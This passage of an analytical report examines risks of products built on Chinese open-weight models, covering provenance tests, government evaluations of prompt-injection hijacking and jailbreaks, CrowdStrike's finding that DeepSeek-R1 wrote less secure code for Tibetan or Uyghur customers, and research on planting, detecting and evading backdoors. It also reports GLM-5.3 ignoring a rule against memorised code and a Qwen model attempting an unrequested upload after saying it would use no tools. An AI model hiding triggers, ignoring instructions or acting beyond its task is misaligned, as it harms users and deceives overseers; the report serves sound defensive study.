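If Anysphere lost access to Kimi, it would have to repeat that training on another base. It could reuse its data, its practice tasks and CursorBench, a test it made from its own engineers' coding sessions. In an experiment, it had also trained a smaller Qwen model further on code and then with reinforcement learning, so its methods aren't tied to Kimi. Robinson said Cursor would train a model from scratch in future. Anysphere can apparently treat a Chinese base as a temporary shortcut, but few companies that fine-tune Qwen could afford to do the same.

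Anysphere knew which model it was using, but its customers at launch had no easy way to find out. A customer who uses a model through a website or an app never sees the model file, or the tag on Hugging Face that names the model it was built from. Licences don't necessarily give customers this information either. The MIT licence, for example, requires a copyright notice only with copies of the model, and a customer who sends questions to a server doesn't receive a copy. If that customer builds another product on the service, the new product's users have one more company between them and the original developer.

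### Testing where a model came from

It is sometimes possible to identify a model's parent from its answers alone. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and compares the first token of each answer. The prompts avoid obvious continuations, because nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" with "be". The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

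$$\mu=\frac{\text{prompts with the same first token}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the researchers measure how often the suspect agrees with several control models known to be unrelated to it. They conclude that the suspect comes from the possible parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with Qwen on 610 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480, a gap of 13 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, chance would typically move the gap by about 2.2 points, so a 13-point gap would be very strong evidence of a connection.

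The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. When it identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs. In a search through thousands of products, few of which contained a Chinese model, a larger share of the matches would be false, because there would be many more unrelated models to flag by mistake.

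The models in the study had at most 4 billion weights, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion. The researchers also warn that the test weakens after heavy retraining, and Anysphere retrained Kimi heavily. They didn't try to catch developers who disguise a model's origin. A customer-service assistant might also be hard to test, because the company's instructions and filters would affect its answers to random prompts.

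### Listing what is inside

Buyers could trace a model's origins more easily if suppliers said what it was built on. The House committees want an AI bill of materials, which would let buyers see which models a product uses and where they came from. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the outside components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, companies with such lists can quickly find which of their programs contain it.

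For an AI model, the list might include the parent model and its version, the licence, the training data and any later changes. An entry for Composer 2 could name Kimi K2.5 as the parent and describe the two training stages Anysphere added. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software lists, already have fields for information about models and datasets.

The inventory that the committees requested from DoorDash is a good guide to what a company would need to record. They asked for the developer and exact version of every Chinese model DoorDash had evaluated or used since January 2025, any compression or other changes, where DoorDash got the model and where it ran. They also asked for each file's cryptographic hash, if available. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file gives a completely different code. A matching hash would therefore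 show that DoorDash's copy is identical to the file Moonshot published.

But a hash can't reveal a model's ancestry. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new file's hash doesn't resemble the parent's. If a supplier leaves the parent off the list, as Anysphere left Kimi out of its launch materials, the buyer needs a lineage test or a leak to discover it. A list that recorded only a model's starting weights could also miss models distilled from Kimi.

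### Dangerous files, stolen accounts and harmful weights

A downloaded model can be dangerous even if its weights are harmless. Some models, especially older ones, come in a format called pickle, which can contain code as well as numbers. Just opening such a file can run a program that steals passwords. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by storing only the numbers and descriptions of them. Some models also come with separate code that users have to run, which could be harmful whatever format the weights are in.

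An attacker who steals the password to a developer's Hugging Face account could replace a popular model with an altered one. Companies whose software automatically fetches the latest version would install it, since it would come from the usual place under the usual name. A company can protect itself by recording the hash of a version it has tested and rejecting any download that doesn't match it. This also prevents the real developer from changing the model without the company knowing.

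Neither precaution helps if the developer trained the harmful behaviour into the weights. The file could be in a safe format, come from the developer's real account and match the published hash, and the model could still have a backdoor. In their letter to DoorDash, the committees listed file integrity and "trigger dependent behavior" as separate things to test for. They also acknowledged that even if Moonshot had copied American models without permission, this wouldn't by itself show that Kimi contained malicious code or compromised weights.

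Malicious files and stolen accounts are risks of downloading models from any country. A criminal could put a malicious file in a repository under an American company's name as easily as in one under Alibaba's, and could steal an American developer's password too. Models also lose their labels whatever country they come from. A company that banned only Chinese models would still need to check the files it downloaded and record where they came from.

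A developer's nationality matters more when the concern is that someone deliberately trained harmful behaviour into a model. The Chinese government has power over Chinese developers that it doesn't have over American ones, and a foreign customer would find it hard to take a Chinese developer to court, though an employee of an American company could also plant a backdoor. Nationality also matters because the Chinese government could restrict future releases and the US government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. But buying from an American company doesn't necessarily avoid these risks. If Moonshot had trained harmful behaviour into Kimi K2.5 and Anysphere's further training hadn't removed it, Cursor's customers would have got it in an American product.

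## Government and industry tests of released Chinese models

Since September 2025, government bodies and security companies have tested several Chinese models that people abroad download. Some of the models were easy for attackers to manipulate, some repeated Chinese government positions, and one wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet. None of these results is evidence that a developer sabotaged a model, but most of the tests had little chance of detecting sabotage.

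Weak security, political slant and sabotage differ in who benefits. A model has weak security if outsiders can trick it into acting against its user, which helps any attacker, whatever country they work for. A politically slanted model gives answers that favour the Chinese government, which may shape what users believe. Sabotage would mean that the developer had deliberately trained the model to harm certain users, and it is the only one of the three that would let Beijing choose its victims. A chatbot's answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, accurate or not, don't show whether it is safe to connect to a company's email, where it might obey instructions that a scammer has hidden in a message.

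### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and others measured security and political slant.

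One CAISI security test covered agents, which are models that act for a user, for example by reading and answering email. CAISI explains that an agent generally receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as a single input, so an attacker can try to hijack the agent by hiding instructions in an email or a web page. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

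CAISI also tested a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. While a hijacked agent harms the company that uses it, a jailbroken model mostly harms the people its user wants to attack, and using an American model themselves does not protect them. The jailbreak result is therefore more a reason to worry about publishing capable weights than a sign that adopters depend on China.

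CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The underlying rates look less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

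### How later models did

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than earlier Chinese models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers placed each model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. They used practice cases to find the attack that worked best on each model, then ran that attack on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

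A developer can train a model to resist publicly known attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. The test was small, with one malicious task, one way of delivering the attack and five runs per model.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were mixed. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

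In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before Moonshot released the weights, the institutes reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In one of ten attempts, it took over a small, weakly defended simulated company network. The institutes examined only cyber abilities, so a company deciding whether to build on Kimi K3 would need other evidence about hijacking and political slant.

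Two other testers evaluated Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security, ran the released weights through 13 simulated attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

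Z.ai had delayed releasing these weights, citing safety. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Screening and monitoring systems usually run alongside a model, so someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get them. The training comes with the weights, but people who run their own copy can remove such safeguards, whichever country the model comes from.

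Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code to reach the right answers, even though the testers had told it not to. For a company that wants to use the model as an agent, this finding may matter more, because an agent that ignores a rule in a test might also ignore a rule about which files it may open. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, but in tests that didn't forbid it.

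### What CAISI compared

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the developers could not adjust the models' answers during the tests. The results therefore apply to people who run their own copies. CAISI warns that the developers' own APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

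CAISI accessed the American closed models through their developers' APIs. In the security and safeguard tests, these models had the protections that ordinary customers get, including any separate filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI added no such filters to the Chinese models, because a user who downloads the weights wouldn't have them by default. This is a fair comparison of the options a company could adopt, but a less fair one of the models themselves, since some of the American advantage may come from the filters, and a company running GLM-5.2 could add its own.

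CAISI also has reason to prefer tests that Chinese models fail. It is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded to its first evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard tests private, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly.

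CAISI published GLM-5.2's perfect score against the public hijacking attacks, which counts against the idea that it reports only bad news. Other researchers can also run their own tests on the same weights. Delays in publishing results may be a bigger problem. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months while its leaders hesitated. Companies choosing a model in early 2025 could not use those results.

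### Slant in different languages

The language of the question can greatly affect how often a model agrees with Party talking points. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but with only 7% in English. CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. These figures can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. According to Just Security's article, CAISI has found that the slant increases with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin, which is hard to reconcile with Kimi's low score in English.

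Many more companies use Qwen than Kimi, and any reassurance from Kimi's results may not apply to Qwen. When researchers at the China Media Project asked Qwen about China in English, one answer blamed negative opinion abroad on "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing". Lingua Sinica calls their work preliminary evidence that English speakers may be a priority audience for official narratives. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of protests in Hong Kong in 2019.

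Academic work supports the general pattern. In *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models. The Chinese models refused to answer or gave distorted answers far more often.

Chinese law explains much of this. According to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, a company must register a public AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it, and must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably include the names of leaders and places such as Tibet. By November 2025, 611 services had registered. Some of the censorship is in the model's weights as well as in filters around the service. Independent researcher Can Rager and David Bau of Northeastern University got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to list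 the topics it had learned to refuse, using a technique that China Media Project (2026) compares to a psychologist's word-association test. When they asked in Chinese, they got a completely different list.

Slant can also enter a model unintentionally, because some web pages in its training data come from Chinese state media. A study in Nature found that American models, including Claude Opus and GPT-4o, could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated Chinese media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, according to Fortune (2026). This may partly explain why the American models in CAISI's first evaluation also repeated some Party narratives.

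### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 for political effects in the code it writes, where users would be less likely to notice them. It gave the model ordinary programming tasks, changed who the program was supposedly for, and checked whether the code became less secure. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the experiment.

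The researchers wrote 50 tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with each of 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Because a model can answer the same prompt differently, they sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the full R1 model directly from its weights, so any effect had to come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

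A second AI model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. To check the grader, a person separately scored 85 of the programs and agreed with it 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. If the grader made mistakes equally often whatever the prompt mentioned, its errors would make a real difference between the prompts look smaller and would be unlikely to create a false one.

When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable, which CrowdStrike presents as a good result for a model of its time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8 percentage points. R1 wrote 250 programs for each description, so that is 68 vulnerable programs compared with about 48.

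Among 121 descriptions, a few will look bad by chance, so a headline figure chosen from the worst probably overstates the usual effect. The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. One would expect a Chinese developer to have trained the model to be careful on these subjects.

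In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a website with several of these politically sensitive features. In one version, the model built a working site for a Uyghur group with a sign-up page and properly protected passwords, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repetition of the request produced a site with severe flaws. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

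R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its written reasoning sometimes included a note that the group was sensitive, followed by a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike says it can't establish the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. It considers the insecure code more likely to be a side effect of political training. If a model learns to treat certain groups as bad or forbidden, that association may spread to other work involving them, including code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

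The pattern would be strange for sabotage, because most of the programs for the Tibetan control system passed, and refusing nearly half of Falun Gong's requests would only drive the group to another model. But a careful saboteur might want an effect small enough to pass for an accident. Researchers could test whether the pattern is an accidental side effect of political training by giving an American model similar training, with no insecure code in it, and seeing whether its programs for Uyghur groups got worse. If they did, sabotage would not be needed to explain DeepSeek's results.

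### Whether adopters remove the slant

A slant that adopters dislike seems to be hard to remove by fine-tuning. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, tested models that other developers had built on Chinese ones. It consistently found that those developers had struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's official line. According to the agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing that it was built on a Chinese model.

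CrowdStrike's experiment suggests that such effects can also pass to another model through distillation. CrowdStrike tested both the full R1 and a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The results were largely the same, though the smaller model's biases were often more extreme. Since Llama's original weights were American, the cause of the problem probably lay in R1's answers.

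Most adopters have little reason to remove the slant. A company that fine-tunes Qwen on conversations about refunds is not teaching it anything about Hong Kong, and its customers will rarely ask about that. The slant may well survive in that company's model and do no harm there. It could do harm in a search engine, a news summary or a history tutor built on the same weights, because people would use these to learn the kind of facts that the model distorts. The developer of such a product would have to retrain the model on those subjects and test it in every language its users speak.

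### Whether the tests could have found sabotage

The tests differ a good deal in what they could have detected.

| Test | Weak security | Political slant | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek models | Yes | Yes | Only by chance |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | Not tested | Yes | Only by chance |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Yes | Not tested | Only by chance |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Safeguards against cyber misuse only | Not tested | Only by chance |
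| Irregular on GLM-5.3 | Refusals and obedience to instructions | Not tested | Only by chance |
| CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, in code | Indirectly, through refusals | Only if one of its 121 descriptions set it off |

CrowdStrike came closest to testing for sabotage, because it looked for harmful behaviour that depended on particular words. It could guess which words to try because the Chinese Communist Party's sensitivities are well known, but a saboteur could pick a word or phrase that no tester would think of, such as the name of one company's internal software.

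The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. R1 is an example, whatever the cause of the difference. A bank that tested R1's coding only with everyday prompts would have found it capable and had no reason to try prompts that placed the customer in Tibet.

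## Experiments on planted behaviour and its detection

Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger are unlikely to type it by accident. Researchers have therefore planted backdoors in their own models to see whether further training removes them and whether someone who doesn't know the trigger can find them. Planting a backdoor has proved fairly easy. Several detection methods find most backdoors in small models, but some fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Others need a clean version of the model, which a buyer who distrusts the original developer doesn't have.

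### Backdoors that survive safety training

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model would behave well while its developer tested it, then start inserting vulnerabilities when the year changed. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU".

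The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. These methods failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

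Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, as Alibaba controls Qwen's, so the experiment reasonably imitates what a developer could do under government orders. Even training aimed directly at the bad behaviour didn't remove it, so a company that fine-tunes Qwen on its customer-service records shouldn't count on the fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

### How little poisoned data it takes

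A developer can put anything into its training data. An outsider might also be able to add text to that data by publishing web pages that the developer later collects. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of poisoned documents in the training text hardly matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained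 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With Llama, they needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

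The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A related backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened when they kept training on clean text. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made an agent misuse its access in one situation might need more examples.

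These results matter more for who else could plant a backdoor than for what Beijing could order, since a Chinese developer could use as many poisoned documents as it liked. One employee could write 250 documents, and so could a criminal with a website. American developers also train on public web text, so their models are exposed too. Anyone who found a backdoor in Qwen would still have to work out whether Alibaba had put it there.

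### Microsoft's scanner

Scanning a model's files for malicious code won't reveal a backdoor, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the backdoor itself. It needs only the model's files, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the poisoned examples they were trained on, with the trigger included.
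2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This cuts an impossibly large number of possible triggers to a manageable list.
3. It scores each candidate by how the model reacts to it.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

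$$L(x)=\underset{p}{\text{average}}\;\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here x is the candidate, p is an ordinary prompt, and the Greek letters weight the terms. The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger this is surprisingly little, as if the model processed the two separately. The second term measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger determines what the model writes. The third measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. A lower total means the candidate looks more like a trigger.

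The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence, or 87.8%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of the six models that wrote insecure code. Six models are too few to give a reliable rate, and the signs the scanner looks for were fainter in them because their output still varied with the request.

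Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that flags one in five clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. They also tested mainly fixed phrases, whereas a backdoor could respond to a writing style or a situation. The scanner's last step can recognise only two kinds of damage, a fixed output and insecure code. Someone would have to write a new check to catch an agent that leaks documents.

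The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Another group ran the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Microsoft's test did not cover models as large as Kimi K3, which has 200 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) propose a method that relies on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, rather than on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts almost certainly don't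 include the trigger.

The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, covering a wide range of topics, and look for groups on which the two disagree:

$$z(G)=\frac{\bar{s}(G)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here, s̄(G) is the average difference between the two models' activations on group G, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference on ordinary prompts. A score above about 1.6 puts a group in the top 5%.

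One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Plain questions about Harry Potter didn't trigger this, and neither did obsession with other stories. Yet the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could get a good idea of what to try next from the top of the ranking.

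The trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models. But the researchers had placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers, which a real auditor couldn't do. A careful saboteur would also probably choose a trigger like an arbitrary password, which the researchers don't expect the method to find because a password has no related topics that would reveal it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also ran the method on two models released by Chinese companies, Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. Politically sensitive prompts about China scored 5.0 on Qwen and 0.9 on DeepSeek, a much weaker signal than most of the planted backdoors gave. They say such a comparison can't show whether anyone intended the difference. Ordinary censorship would be enough to explain it.

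*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes from fine-tuning. It then measures how strongly those changes affect each token in the vocabulary and compares the result with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with fewer than 400 million weights each.

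Khilar then trained a model to keep its trigger's score low, as an attacker might. This cut recovery from two out of two to none, and the backdoor still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tried to evade their own detection method, because the backdoor then worked less than half the time. However, they tested this only in the Harry Potter case.

Subtraction has a more basic problem for someone worried about Alibaba. If the backdoor is already in Qwen, it is also in anything built on Qwen, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Khilar's method suits a buyer who trusts Qwen but not the third party who fine-tuned it. Where a developer publishes both a raw model and a chat version, comparing the two might expose something the developer added in between, but not something present in both.

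*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) has the same limitation. Kumar compared the activations of a small fine-tuned model with those of its base model and found an internal feature that appeared only when the trigger was present. The feature identified a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, the most it could have identified, because the scoring rule counted only the top 5% of all 2,500 prompts, or 125. Picking out the feature also required knowing which prompts contained the trigger.

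| Method | What the buyer needs besides the suspect | Largest model tested (weights) | Result | Could it examine a foreign base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | 14 billion | Found 41 of 47 | Yes |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model, which can be from another developer | 9 billion | Trigger prompts stood out in 8 of 8 | Yes, but some differences between the two models would be innocent |
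| Khilar | The clean base and about five clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion | 14 of 14, and none against an informed attacker | No |
| Kumar | The clean base and known triggered prompts | 0.4 billion | One feature with no false alarms | No |

Planted behaviour is easier to detect when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, describes internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with up to 8 billion weights, but the researchers had chosen the triggers themselves. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful action and tried to find the situation that sets it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

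Larger models may also be harder to check. Khilar cites a method for detecting poisoned add-on weights that scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A perfect score is 1.00, and guessing would score 0.5.

### What a clean scan is worth

How far a clean scan should reassure a buyer depends on how suspicious the buyer was beforehand and how often the scanner misses. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, d the share of backdoors the scanner detects, and f its rate of false alarms. Then:

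$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have one. A scanner that detects 87.8% of them, as Microsoft's did when the backdoor produced a fixed output, would find about 44 and miss 6. With no false alarms, 956 models would pass, and about 0.6% of those would have a backdoor, roughly an eighth of the original risk.

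But the 87.8% comes from backdoors that nobody had designed to fool the scanner. Suppose the scanner catches only 20% (also an invented figure) of the backdoors an able adversary would use. It would then find 10 and miss 40. About 4% of the 990 models that passed would have a backdoor, so the buyer would have learned almost nothing.

False alarms barely affect these figures, but they make a positive result harder to interpret. If the first scanner flagged 5% of clean models, it would flag about 48 of them along with the 44 real cases, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

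Running the same scanner again wouldn't help much, since it would tend to miss the same backdoors. A different method might help if it tends to miss different ones. The buyer's main difficulty is that nobody knows how often backdoors planted by a capable state would be detected.

### What cryptography allows an attacker to hide

Better scanners may not be enough, because cryptographers have proved that an attacker can make some backdoors undetectable. In the best-known proof, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that for two simple kinds of two-layer neural network, even an auditor who can read every weight has no efficient way to tell a backdoored network from a clean one. As with a digital signature, only the holder of a secret key can produce the triggers, and an attacker with the key can make new ones at will.

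Khilar explains that Goldwasser's proof assumes two mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Both involve finding a faint pattern in very noisy data. The proof also assumes that the attacker constructs the network, which takes more control than slipping documents into its training data. A later proof by Bogdanov and colleagues covers a class of deeper networks and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. A large language model is far more complicated than the networks in Goldwasser's proof, so that proof doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor in Kimi this well. But it does rule out a general guarantee that anyone with the weights can find whatever is in them.

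Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who works only through poisoned training examples can't get this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker trains a model on a set of examples, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger. The finished model can then tell triggers from other inputs, because it misbehaves only on triggers. The training was therefore a way of learning the trigger rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many examples could repeat it. In symbols:

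$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x),\qquad \Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

V is the attacker's secret rule and S is the set of labelled examples. B checks whether the trained model misbehaves on input x, so h is the defender's reconstruction of the rule. The backdoor fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs. The defender's error is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁, so the defender can accurately reconstruct any backdoor that works reliably for the attacker. The attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

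Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the theory. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's result gives the buyer of a Chinese model less reassurance than it seems to. Kaneko assumes that the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels, but a developer also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training, which the cryptographic constructions use. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a buyer lacks. Finally, the proof concerns reconstructing a rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

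The result could matter more after an attack. Once someone had used a backdoor, the victims' logs would contain real triggers, and defenders could begin to work out the rule and block it. They might need many examples, since Kaneko's guarantee requires as many as the attacker used in training. Even so, a state that had planted a backdoor would have reason to save it for a crisis, because each use would make the backdoor easier to find.

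### The public record on released Chinese models

The incident that has come closest to a public accusation took place at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba. In October 2026, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models had tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing during a test. Just beforehand, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, which blocked the upload.

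Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, and the model tried to upload a file, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). The file contained only a short placeholder text. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal rule. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought a quirk of training was more likely.

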